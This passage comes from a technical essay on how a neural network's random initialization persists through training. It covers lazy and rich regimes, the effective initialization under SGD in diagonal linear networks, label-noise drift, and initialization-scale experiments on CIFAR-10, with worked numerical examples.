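Because a lazy network is a linear model in its weights, it has a null space too, and part of its random starting function survives there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly which part:

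final function = (fit to the data from a zero start) + (starting function) − (fit to the starting function's own values at the training inputs, from a zero start).

In the linear example, the starting function is 3x₁ + x₂, and a zero start would have led to x₁ + x₂. The starting function equals 4 at the training point, and a zero start would fit that value with 2x₁ + 2x₂. The formula gives (1, 1) + (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), as before. Training corrects the random starting function only as far as the training examples determine it. On average over random starts with a mean of zero, what remains of the starting function can only increase the expected squared error on new data.

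The same analysis tests premise 4, because the final function is the same for many regression losses. The theorem covers the error raised to any power above 1. The misfit shrinks exponentially with a squared loss, but only about as 1/√t with the fourth power. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a network with both losses from the same starting weights on four points of a sine curve, and the two final functions also matched at the 500 test points. In this regime, without noise or weight decay, a slow fit keeps exactly as much of the start as a fast one, because there is no force on the leftover for a fast fit to cut short. The result does not extend to cross-entropy, under which the weights grow without limit.

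A simple change to the starting weights removes the random function. Zhang, Xu and colleagues train two copies of a network with identical starting weights and use the difference between their outputs, divided by √2. The combined output starts at exactly zero, while the slopes that govern lazy training stay equivalent. On Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and 106 test examples, the change gave a much lower test error and a faster fall in training loss. Here the faster fit left less of the starting point in the final function, the opposite of premise 4's prediction.

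Later theory suggests that what remains of the random starting function could greatly increase error on new data. In *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Chen, Li and Lin (2024) found that for very wide lazy networks with ordinary random starting weights, this error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input dimensions. This holds even if the true function is smooth and training stops at the best moment. With 27 input dimensions, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as much data. The error falls this slowly because the starting function is too rough for the training examples to determine its values between them. Real networks do well with far more input dimensions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the lazy theory may not explain their performance.

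### What lazy networks lose

Chizat and colleagues had doubted this from the start. They trained two-layer networks to imitate a small network with three neurons. With small starting weights, the trained network's neurons turned toward the directions of those three neurons. With large starting weights, the network still fitted the training data, but its neurons hardly moved, and its error on new data rose to that of the linearized model.

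Chizat and colleagues also compared ordinary and lazy versions of two widened image networks on CIFAR-10, with α set to ten million for the lazy versions. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for a ResNet. Linear methods with untrained features had reached 82 to 84 percent in earlier work, so the lack of feature learning can't account for the whole drop. The lazy networks classified only 61.0 and 55.0 percent of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute the low training accuracy to poor conditioning, which means some directions in the linearized model have such small slopes that training barely moves along them. Exponential convergence can still be extremely slow in those directions, so lazy training is not always fast.

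A lazy network that starts from the zero function has no random initial output left over after training. It still has to fit the data using the features it started with, whereas a network in the rich regime can learn new ones.

### The relative size of the layers

The early papers mostly used the overall scale of the starting weights to explain which of the two regimes a network trains in. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) showed that the relative size of the layers matters too. They solved a linear network with one hidden neuron, whose output is a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Gradient flow in this network conserves the imbalance a² − w₁² − w₂². They call a start upstream if the imbalance is positive, which makes the earlier layer learn faster, and downstream if it is negative.

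We can apply their result to the example with the point (1, 1) and the answer 2. Suppose one network starts with a = 10 and w = (0.003, 0.001), and another with a = 0.001 and w = (30, 10). Both start with the same function, 0.03x₁ + 0.01x₂, which is almost zero. In the first, upstream network, training changes almost only w and ends close to the smallest solution, at about 1.01x₁ + 0.99x₂. In the second, downstream network, training changes a while w keeps its direction, and the function ends at about 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. This function keeps the 3-to-1 ratio of the random starting weights in w, even though it started near zero, because w was so much larger than a.

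Linear networks whose layers all have the same width become lazy when the imbalance is large in either direction, and rich when it is near zero. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives a procedure for building starting weights with a chosen imbalance, so researchers can vary the imbalance separately from the overall scale.

Networks with ReLU neurons behave differently. A ReLU neuron is active for inputs on one side of a boundary and outputs zero on the other. Kunin and colleagues found that a downstream start keeps these boundaries fixed, and the network only reweights the neurons it already has. With an upstream start and a small overall scale, the boundaries turn quickly while the weights move only a short distance. This changes the features a great deal, so the network is in the rich regime. These starts gave the lowest test error in the same imitation task that Chizat and colleagues had used.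 Small movement in the weights is therefore a reliable sign of lazy training only if the features also stay fixed, and fast learning in the early layers can help a network move away from its random starting features.

### Traces in language models

Language models also keep detectable traces of their starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared small models before and after training on about 10 billion tokens. Statistical tests linked each trained model to its random start, with p-values below 0.01. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could tell apart the text of models that differed only in their starting weights. Tests at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens showed that the models grew more alike with training. A statistically detectable trace does not necessarily affect a model's performance, so these findings are much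 weaker evidence of harm than the accuracy differences that Das and colleagues measured in image networks.

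## How the loss along the way shapes the final solution

In the two-weight network of the previous section, gradient descent reduced the imbalance between the layers at a rate proportional to the loss. This reduction had little effect at a small learning rate. SGD makes the reduction stronger, which can change the function that a diagonal linear network learns. For this model, the argument about timing is a theorem. The outcome depends on the loss integral ∫L dt, the training loss summed over the whole of training. The larger the integral, the more the trained network resembles one that started from smaller weights.

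### Two weights for each coefficient

The task is sparse regression, in which a model predicts a number from many features but only a few of them matter. The prediction is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … , with one coefficient for each feature. There are fewer training examples than features, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. A diagonal linear network builds each coefficient from two weights:

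β = w₊² − w₋².

Each coefficient uses a pair of weights partly because a single square could never be negative. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) adds that the pair lets training start from the zero function. If both weights start at the same nonzero value α, every coefficient starts at zero but the weights can still move. With only one weight per coefficient, all the weights would have to start at zero, where the gradient is also zero, so training would never begin.

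If we set u = w₊ + w₋ and v = w₊ − w₋, the coefficient becomes uv. The model is therefore a set of two-weight networks, one for each feature, and the imbalance u² − v² equals 4w₊w₋.

A small example has three features and two training points, (√2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, √2), both with the answer 1. Each feature has a mean square of 1. The coefficients (0, 1, 0) fit both points using only the middle feature, and they have the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of any exact fit. The exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about (0.35, 0.50, 0.35), which uses all three features.

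### How the starting scale selects a solution

Let r be the prediction minus the right answer on one example, and let the loss L be a quarter of the average of r². For a given coefficient, let g be the average of r times the feature's value over the examples in the current step. Each step then makes the changes

w₊ → (1 − ηg)w₊ and w₋ → (1 + ηg)w₋,

where η is the learning rate. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance, so the product of the two weights stays at α². We can therefore write w₊ = αe^(s/2) and w₋ = αe^(−s/2), which gives

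β = α²(e^s − e^(−s)).

Each coefficient has its own s, which is a weighted sum of that feature's values in the training examples. The weighting is the same for all coefficients. For a given α, only one exact fit has this form, and gradient flow ends there.

If α is large, a small s is enough to fit the data. The bracket is then close to 2s, so the coefficients are simply weighted sums of the inputs, as in an ordinary linear model that starts at zero. If α is small, s has to become large, and the exponential turns moderate differences in s into huge differences between coefficients. In the example, the middle feature's s is always √2 times that of the other two. Gradient flow leads to these solutions:

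| Starting scale α | Final coefficients | ℓ1 norm | Loss integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.35) | 1.21 | 0.00016 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.35) | 1.21 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | (0.20, 0.71, 0.20) | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | (0.06, 0.91, 0.06) | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | (0.02, 0.98, 0.02) | 1.01 | 1.6 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest value of

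Q(β) = Σ [β arcsinh(β/2α²) − √(β² + 4α⁴) + 2α²],

where the sum runs over the coefficients and arcsinh is the inverse of (e^s − e^(−s))/2. For large α, each term is close to β²/4α², so the smallest Q means the smallest ℓ2 norm. For small α, each term is roughly |β| ln(1/α²), so the smallest Q means the smallest ℓ1 norm.

A moderately large α gives almost exactly the ℓ2 solution, but Woodworth and colleagues found that α has to be exponentially small to come close to the ℓ1 solution. They suggest this may explain why experimenters have had trouble observing the sparse ℓ1 limit in related models.

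Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but they differ in how many random examples they need to predict well. If only k of d features have nonzero coefficients, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of k ln d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d.

### How noise shrinks the starting scale

Finite steps erode the product of the two weights. Each one multiplies it by

(1 − ηg)(1 + ηg) = 1 − η²g².

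The product shrinks whether g is positive or negative, so if one example pushes a coefficient up and the next pushes it back down, the coefficient hardly changes but the product shrinks twice. By the end of training, the product has fallen from α² to a smaller value, α∞². The ratio of the weights keeps almost the same form as before, so the network ends at the exact fit that noiseless descent would reach from a starting scale of α∞, called the effective initialization.

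How small it becomes depends on the sum of η²g² over all steps. Under SGD with one example per step, g is r times the feature's value x, and the average of g² is roughly the average of r² times the average of x². The average of r² is 4L by the definition of the loss. The averages of x² for the different features are the diagonal entries of XᵀX/n, where X is the table of the n training inputs. Each step advances the time t by η, so the sum of 4η²L over the steps is 4η∫L dt. This is the exponent by which the product shrinks when a feature's average x² is 1. The scale is the square root of the product, which halves the exponent:

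α∞ = α · exp(−2η · diag(XᵀX/n) · ∫L dt).

Pesme and colleagues proved this formula for a continuous-time model, gradient flow with added noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. They assumed that all examples have about the same loss and neglected a small correlation between the examples' errors. The theorem holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the learning rate is low enough. The hardest part of the proof was showing that training reaches an exact fit, which Woodworth and colleagues had assumed.

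The bound on the learning rate is very conservative. For a 99 percent probability, it is more than 2,000 times smaller than the rule of thumb that Pesme and colleagues suggest, which is roughly 1 divided by the product of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n and the ℓ1 norm of the sparse solution. In their experiments, they used the largest learning rate at which training still converged.

### The formula in numbers

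Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, every feature has unit variance, and the loss falls as e^(−t/τ). The loss integral is then τ, and the formula multiplies the starting scale by a shrink factor of e^(−0.2τ). If τ = 5, the loss falls to 37 percent of its value every 50 steps, and the shrink factor is also 0.37. If τ = 50, the loss takes ten times as many steps to fall that far, and the shrink factor is the tenth power of the earlier one, about 0.000045.

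In the three-feature example with α = 0.1, the two outer coefficients would be 0.20 without noise. A shrink factor of 0.37 would lower them to 0.13. A factor of 0.000045 would lower them to 0.0007, so the slow run would end almost exactly at the sparse solution.

These figures only illustrate the formula, because the data, the starting scale and the learning rate determine the path of the loss. In the example, the loss integral for gradient flow is 0.40 at α = 0.1. If SGD has a similar integral, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a shrink factor of only 0.92, which lowers the outer coefficients from 0.204 to about 0.197.

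Pesme and colleagues also proved general bounds on the loss integral. For small α, the integral is of the order of ‖β‖₁ ln(‖β‖₁/α²), where β is the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Lowering α increases the integral, but only logarithmically. Under a slightly stronger assumption about the size of the coefficients, the ratio α∞/α is at most a power of α²/‖β‖₁, because the logarithm appears inside an exponential. So the noise helps most, in relative terms, when the starting scale α is already small.

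### Testing the effective initialization

Pesme and colleagues tested the theorem on 40 examples with 100 Gaussian features, computing the answers from five nonzero coefficients with no added noise. Full-batch gradient descent and SGD used the same learning rate. SGD found solutions with lower error on new data across a range of starting scales, and the errors differed by more than a factor of ten. They also compared gradient descent at α = 0.1 with two SGD runs that differed only in the random choice of examples. Both SGD runs did better than gradient descent, and the one with the larger loss integral did best. Two runs are too few to establish a general relationship between the loss integral and error on new data.

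The researchers tested this more directly by restarting gradient descent from the effective initialization. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, added up its loss over the run, and used the formula to calculate α∞ for each of the 100 coefficients. Gradient descent from those values reached nearly the same solution as SGD. Its error on new data also fell about as fast per step as SGD's, which the theorem does not explain.

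In a third experiment, the researchers added label noise by randomly shifting the right answer up or down by 2δ at each step. This replaces L with L + δ² in the formula, so the starting scale can keep shrinking even when the loss is already low. The noise made the solutions sparser, but too much of it slowed the improvement on new data or kept the weights from settling, so δ has to fade for the theorem to apply.

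In SGD, the random movement of the weights shrinks the starting scale. The loss matters because it normally sets the size of that movement, but label noise separates the two.

### Slowness without noise

A lower learning rate makes training slower but weakens the effect. The time t already includes the learning rate, so a run with a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as many steps to cover the same path, with about the same loss integral. The exponent in the formula has another factor of η, so the exponent becomes about ten times smaller. In the three-feature example, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 makes training a hundred times longer and moves the shrink factor from 0.92 to 0.9992. As η goes to zero, α∞ approaches α, however many steps training takes.

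This rules out reading premise 4 as a claim that slow fitting is valuable in itself. In the table of starting scales, the starting scale determined both the loss integral and the sparsity of the solution. Those runs had no noise, so their larger loss integrals did not cause their sparser solutions.

SGD's noise also has little effect if the loss vanishes quickly. When the initialization scale α is very large, the network is in the lazy regime and fits the data almost immediately. Nishiyama and Imaizumi calculate that this takes time of order 1/α², compared with ln(1/α) when α is small. Pesme and colleagues observed in experiments that the loss integral under SGD goes to zero as α grows, though they did not prove it. In that limit, SGD and gradient descent reach the same solution.

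Under gradient flow, the loss integral in the example is 1/(64α²) at large α, or 0.00016 at α = 10. With weights this large, training is stable only if the learning rate is below about 0.0025. If the integral is similar under SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 changes the starting scale by less than one part in a million. Because of this early loss collapse, the network keeps the ℓ2 solution that its large starting scale selects.

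### When large steps make the solution less sparse

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the theorem for training in discrete steps instead of continuous time. It covers any batch size, including the full dataset, and uses the exact factors 1 − η²g². Full-batch gradient descent also takes finite steps, so it too shrinks the starting scale. The paper calls the amount of shrinkage, ln(α²/α∞²), the gain. It proves that the expected total gain over all coefficients lies between two constant multiples of η² times the loss summed over the steps.

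For Gaussian inputs, the gain is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so it is about n times larger for single-example SGD than for gradient descent on all n examples. Raising the learning rate increases the gain even though training takes fewer steps.

A larger gain did not always produce a sparser solution. In an experiment by Even and colleagues with 20 examples, 30 features and three nonzero coefficients, higher learning rates lowered test loss for SGD but raised it for full-batch gradient descent. They traced the difference to how the gain is distributed across coefficients.

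The three-feature example shows how this can happen. Early in training, both examples have the same error r. A full-batch step averages them, which gives g² = r² for the middle coefficient but only r²/2 for the outer two. SGD uses one example at a time, and its average g² is r² for all three. Suppose that η²r² adds up to 1 over training, and that α = 0.1:

| Training | Effective scale, middle | Effective scale, outer | Final coefficients |
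|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.100 | 0.100 | (0.20, 0.71, 0.20) |
| SGD | 0.061 | 0.061 | (0.16, 0.77, 0.16) |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.061 | 0.078 | (0.24, 0.66, 0.24) |

Gradient descent ended farther from the sparse solution than gradient flow did, even though it shrank every starting scale. A coefficient with a smaller starting scale grows less easily, and full-batch steps shrink the scale most for the one coefficient that the sparse solution requires. In effect, training minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm that penalizes the useful feature most. The same distortion can occur under SGD if the useful features have a much larger variance than the others, because the diagonal term in the formula then shrinks their scales faster.

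Even and colleagues found this pattern in larger problems. When the inputs are Gaussian, the first full-batch gradient is close to the negative of the true coefficient vector, so its squared entries are large for the useful features and nearly zero for the rest. The squared gradients of single examples are about equally large for all features. In 100 runs of each method, with 50 examples, 100 features and four nonzero coefficients, the gain was concentrated on the useful features under gradient descent and spread evenly under SGD. The first few steps largely determine this distribution, though this is an empirical observation and not part of the theorem.

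The contrast is greatest at the edge of stability, where the learning rate is just below the value at which training would diverge. The loss bounces up and down for a long time before it falls, so its sum over the steps can become arbitrarily large. Under full-batch gradient descent, this large sum does not make the network simpler, because the bouncing affects mainly the useful coefficients and gradually pushes them toward zero. Under SGD, the fluctuations affect all coefficients and the solution becomes sparser. Even and colleagues present their account of this regime as insight, without a formal proof.

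*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) shows that large full-batch steps can also help when the average of the features is not zero. They can move gradient descent from the lazy regime to the sparse one, even where gradient flow would have stayed lazy. Whether a large step helps therefore depends on the data as well as on the noise. The argument concerns which solutions are stable, meaning that gradient descent at a given step size returns to them after a small disturbance.

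### Deeper networks and other architectures

Part of the result extends to diagonal networks of any depth, in which each coefficient is a product of more than two weights. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, proved that when the steps are small enough, both gradient descent and SGD converge to the point that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start. The two starting points differ by an amount at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work on these deeper networks extended results from gradient flow to gradient descent by bounding the error of each step, which required exponentially small steps.

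Their proof bounds the shift by a constant times the sum of η²L over the steps, the same quantity that controls the gain in two-layer networks. If the loss falls sharply early in training, the sum is small and the network provably ends close to the gradient-flow solution. A large sum does not guarantee a large shift, because the bound is only an upper limit. For networks with nonnegative coefficients, the proof also shows that every step moves the effective start toward a smaller scale, but as the three-feature example showed, this does not always make the solution sparser.

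Noise can have a similar effect on other architectures, even when training leads them to a different kind of simplicity. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, studied linear networks in which each weight matrix is the product of one column and one row. Such a network behaves like an ordinary linear network with a special starting point. A diagonal network does not, because gradient descent destroys the diagonal pattern as soon as the other connections are available. When started very close to zero, the rank-1 network reaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which a diagonal network reaches from a large start.

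SGD adds a term to the quantity that the rank-1 network minimizes. This term accumulates during training at a rate proportional to the learning rate and the current loss, and inversely proportional to the batch size. It points roughly along the starting function and counteracts that function's influence. In one run, the accumulated term had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the starting coefficients. The term disappears in a one-layer network, which is consistent with SGD and gradient descent reaching the same solution in ordinary linear regression. Lyu and Zhu did not solve for the term's exact size, so they explain only qualitatively how it weakens initialization memory.

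Their experiments used 40 examples with 100 features, 20 of which mattered. In three-layer rank-1 networks and four-layer ordinary linear networks, SGD ended closer than gradient descent to both the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm and the true coefficients. Four-layer ReLU networks also had a lower test error with SGD at each of three initialization scales. These results support the idea that noise reduces dependence on initialization in networks other than the diagonal model. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the experiments compared training with and without noise but did not separately vary how long the loss stayed high.

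## Forces that keep acting after the data are fitted

SGD's own noise fades as the loss falls, so the loss integral determines how much that noise simplifies a diagonal linear network. Premise 2 holds for this noise, but not for weight decay or new label noise added at each step. Either one can keep changing a network long after it fits the data, so an early fit may not preserve the network's random initialization.

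### Why noisy labels push in one direction

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) analyses SGD on a squared loss when every step replaces the right answer y with a slightly wrong one, y + ε, where ε is a new random number with mean zero. The step becomes −η(f(x) − y − ε)∇f(x). At an exact fit, f(x) equals y, but a step of ηε∇f(x) remains.

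These steps average to zero but still have a lasting effect, and the two-weight network shows why. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and training has reached the exact fit ab = 1 at (2, 0.5), where the imbalance D = a² − b² is 3.75. If the label is too high by 0.5, the next step leads to (2.05, 0.7), and if it is too low by 0.5, to (1.95, 0.3). These steps are opposite, but both reduce D to 3.71. Gradient flow would move the weights along a curve on which D is constant, whereas a straight step in either direction leaves that curve on the side where D is smaller.

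With label noise, the formula for finite steps becomes

D(new) = D(old) × (1 − 4η²(ab − 1 − ε)²).

The squared term, which was the loss in the earlier formula, now averages at least σ², the variance of ε, throughout training.

With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a run from (2, 0) removes 99 percent of the misfit in about 50 steps. The imbalance then shrinks by about 0.01 percent per step and takes 46,000 steps to fall by 99 percent, which brings the weights close to the smallest solution, (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.001, the fit takes ten times as long and the imbalance takes a hundred times as long to shrink. The drawback is that the output never settles, and at η = 0.01 it keeps fluctuating around 1 by about 0.07.

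Das and colleagues ran a version of this experiment that started from (1, 6) and cycled the target through 0, 1 and 2. No pair of weights fits all three targets, so the cycle acts like label noise around 1. SGD brought the imbalance D from −35 to about zero within 50,000 steps. This agrees with the formula, which predicts that D shrinks to 37 percent of its value about every 3,750 steps at η = 0.01. Adam also brought D to about zero with the cycling target, although it had stalled at −27 with a fixed one.

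### The drift in larger networks

Blanc and colleagues extended this reasoning to networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions. Label noise keeps knocking the weights off the exact fit and the loss keeps pulling them back, which spreads the weights over a distance of order √η around the fit. The slopes ∇f vary slightly over that distance, so the pulls do not quite cancel on average, leaving a push of order η² per step toward smaller slopes. The loss counteracts this push in directions that change the outputs on the training data, but in all other directions the push accumulates. Fitting moves the weights by order η per step, so this drift takes about 1/η times as long as the fit.

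The quantity that the drift lowers is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²,

the average squared size of the output's slopes over the n training examples. In the two-weight network the slopes are b and a, so R is a² + b², and among exact fits it is smallest when the weights are balanced. Blanc and colleagues proved that, for a small enough learning rate, the weights very probably leave the neighbourhood of an exact fit if R slopes downward along the set of exact fits, and otherwise stay near it for a long time.

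The effect depends on the slopes changing as the weights move. In a linear model the slopes are the inputs, so R is constant and there is no drift. Label noise therefore never removes a leftover in the null space of the data, such as (1, −1) in the earlier linear example. Blanc and colleagues also found no such regularization, in theory or in practice, in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer.

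### A curve that gets shorter

The drift is easy to see in a network with one input and one output, because its function is a curve. Blanc and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a few points and tracked the length of its curve. Without label noise, the loss fell to zero and the length settled at about 5.2. With label noise, the loss first came close to zero, and then the length fell to about 4.3 over a much longer time, while the curve stayed close to the points.

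In a similar test with 12 points, runs without noise produced wiggly curves that differed between random starts, while runs with noise produced nearly straight lines between neighbouring points whatever the start. According to the theory, this happens because if a curve switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the points require, some small change in the weights lowers R without changing the fit. The proof needs a convention for the slope at the ReLU's kink, where the general theorem does not apply.

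The drift also improved predictions in a larger problem. Blanc and colleagues used 2,500 random measurements to try to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, meaning that all its rows are combinations of just five. Training error quickly went to zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without noise but eventually went to zero with it, after a time proportional to 1/η².

Blanc and colleagues make the argument about timing in the same paper, as a suggestion for future work. Adding label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with the label y + δ and one with y − δ. No function can fit both, so they suggest that data which are merely hard to fit might have the same effect without added noise. If the loss falls too quickly, they write, training converges "before the model has a chance to forget its initialization". The general result they hope for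 would require SGD's updates to stay large for enough steps, and a fast fit would end those updates too soon.

### Escaping the lazy regime

The theorem by Blanc and colleagues covers η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. That distance shrinks with the learning rate η, so the theorem does not establish where a long drift ends. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, followed the drift for a number of steps of order 1/η², long enough for the weights to move a substantial distance.

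They did this by separating the fast motion from the slow. At each moment, they tracked the exact fit that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. Following the loss gradient does not change this fit, since gradient flow from any later point on the same path ends there too. Any change in the fit therefore comes from the noise. In the limit of small learning rates, label noise moves the fit along a smooth path that lowers the sharpness of the loss, the sum of its curvatures in all directions. For a squared loss, the sharpness at an exact fit is proportional to R, so this is the same drift over a longer period.

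Li and colleagues applied the result to diagonal linear networks, where R is a weighted sum of w₊² + w₋² over the coefficients. For a given coefficient β = w₊² − w₋², the term w₊² + w₋² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and then it equals |β|. Label noise therefore leads to the fit with the smallest weighted ℓ1 norm from almost any start, however large. If few coefficients are nonzero, training with label noise can recover them from far fewer examples than gradient descent needs in the lazy regime. In that regime, with n examples and d features, gradient descent's expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, it removes at most a tenth of that error.

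In the three-feature example, with a starting scale of 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, the loss collapsed before SGD's own noise had any real effect. Label noise with σ = 1 would reduce the scale from 10 to 0.01 in somewhat more than ten million steps, and the two unneeded coefficients would fall from 0.35 to about 0.06. The effect of the early loss collapse can therefore be reversed here, but this takes far longer than fitting the data. The theorem guarantees recovery in T/η² steps for a small enough η, but does not specify T or how small η must be.

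In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a network in which both layers learn and every input connects to every neuron. From the standard random initialization, ordinary SGD would stay in the lazy regime. Label noise makes the small second-layer weights oscillate, and each oscillation shrinks the larger first-layer weights, much as oscillation shrank the imbalance in the two-weight network. With m neurons, all of them leave the lazy regime after 1/(σ²η²√m) steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and then turn toward the true coefficients.

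In the theorem, a network stops being lazy once any neuron has moved farther than 1/√m, so it can leave the lazy regime after a very small movement. The proof also requires a learning rate far below those used in practice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary learning rate and no weight decay. At each step, they made new random changes to 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels. This raised test accuracy modestly, by about 1.5 percentage points.

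### Which kinds of noise survive a perfect fit

Dropout, another common source of noise, switches off randomly chosen neurons or weights at each step. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares dropout, label noise and the mini-batch noise of ordinary SGD when training starts near the set of exact fits. It finds that the three move the weights along that set at very different speeds.

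The difference appears when one averages the loss over the noise. With dropout, the average contains an extra term that depends on the weights, and this term acts like an explicit penalty of strength σ². With label noise, the average of (f(x) − y − ε)² is just (f(x) − y)² + σ². The extra term is a constant with no slope, so only the weaker push of order η² remains. Mini-batch noise vanishes altogether at an exact fit. The table adds weight decay for comparison:

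| Force | Steps for a substantial drift | Example at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | about 1/(ησ²) | 1,000 for σ² = 0.1 |
| Fresh label noise | about 1/(η²σ²) | 100,000 for σ² = 0.1 |
| Weight decay | about 1/(ηλ) | 100,000 for λ = 0.001 |
| Mini-batch noise | no drift on either noise timescale | none |

The last row supports premise 2 for ordinary SGD with a squared loss. Shalova and colleagues conclude that once such training has reached zero loss, it needs additional noise to regularize it. Their proofs cover the limit of small learning rates, and training with large steps can behave differently.

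### Starting scale in image networks

Das and colleagues ran the most extensive test of initialization memory in deep networks, with 6,250 training runs on CIFAR-10. They combined 25 starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers, five batch sizes from 16 to 256 and ten random seeds. A starting scale of 1 gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. Each run trained a nine-layer ResNet for 300 epochs with cross-entropy loss, and the learning rate fell from 0.001 almost to zero along a cosine curve. They measured test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

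Plain SGD at batch size 128 produced the spread of 26.5 points between the best and the worst scale. Its test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although it fitted the training images at every scale. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and 4.0 with Muon, which evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. Adam ran without weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its smaller spread.

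Das and colleagues continued training with SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.001 for 5,000 epochs, but the spread stayed at about 26 points. We would expect this from premises 2 and 3 for a network whose loss has collapsed.

The networks used batch normalization (BatchNorm), which rescales each neuron's signals to a standard size. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant therefore hardly changes the function, and the starting scale mainly affects how far each step turns the weights. Larger weights have smaller gradients, and a step of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. With SGD, the angle per step is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the scale, so at the start of training, weights of scale 2.5 turn about 625 times more slowly than weights of scale 0.1. Adam compensates for the smaller gradients, which reduces the factor to about 25. These tiny steps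 leave the random features almost in place, which probably explains part of the memory in this experiment.

With 56 layers and the largest starting scale, SGD reached only 60.7 percent accuracy on the training images at batch size 128, so its spread of 24.2 points reflects a failure to fit as well as memory. In the nine-layer network, random crops and flips of the images reduced SGD's spread from 26.5 to 18.9 points. With the same crops and flips, replacing BatchNorm with LayerNorm, which normalizes each image separately, gave a spread of 15.2 points, so the memory also occurs without BatchNorm.

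### Fast and slow fits

Results under plain SGD at batch size 128 were the opposite of what premise 4 predicts, which is that the fastest fits keep the most of their random start. Networks with the smallest starting scale took 11 epochs to fit 99.5 percent of the training images and generalized best, while those with the largest took 79 epochs and generalized worst. (The same paper also gives 13 and 222 epochs, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the order is the same.) Because of BatchNorm, the starting scale changed both the speed and the effective step size, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of speed from the effects of factors that usually change with it.

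Comparing optimizers at the same starting scale is more informative. The table also includes SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and a standard tuned recipe. The recipe uses a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay, and random crops and flips. All runs used batch size 128.

| Training | Epochs to fit from scale 2.5 | Accuracy from scale 0.1 | Accuracy from scale 2.5 |
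|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79 | 85.6% | 58.7% |
| SGD with momentum | 12 | 88.4% | 63.0% |
| Adam | 15 | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Tuned SGD | 167 | 94.2% | 94.2% |

The accuracies are for test images in the last row and for validation images in the others. SGD with momentum and Adam fitted the data almost equally fast, but their final accuracies from the large starting scale differed by 22 points. Plain SGD and the tuned recipe were both slow, but accuracy depended strongly on the starting scale for one and not at all for the other. Speed alone therefore does not determine how much the starting scale affects the final accuracy.

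Adam also reduced the memory after the fit. Starting from the largest scale, its validation accuracy rose from 79.9 percent when it first fitted the training images to 85.1 percent at the selected epoch, about 40 epochs later. Plain SGD's accuracy hardly changed over the corresponding period. At batch size 16, however, Adam had already closed most of the gap by the time it fitted the data, so simplification need not come after fitting.

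### Three measures of forgetting time

Each source of regularization has its own forgetting time. Das and colleagues therefore measure the accumulated amount with three sums over the training steps, where ηₖ is the learning rate at step k and b is the batch size:

- (1/b) Σηₖ² for the noise in SGD. Finite steps change the imbalance between layers only at order η², and the variance of mini-batch noise is proportional to 1/b.
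- λ Σηₖ for weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step. The same slow pull can produce grokking.
- Σηₖ for Adam and related optimizers, which can change the imbalance at order η.

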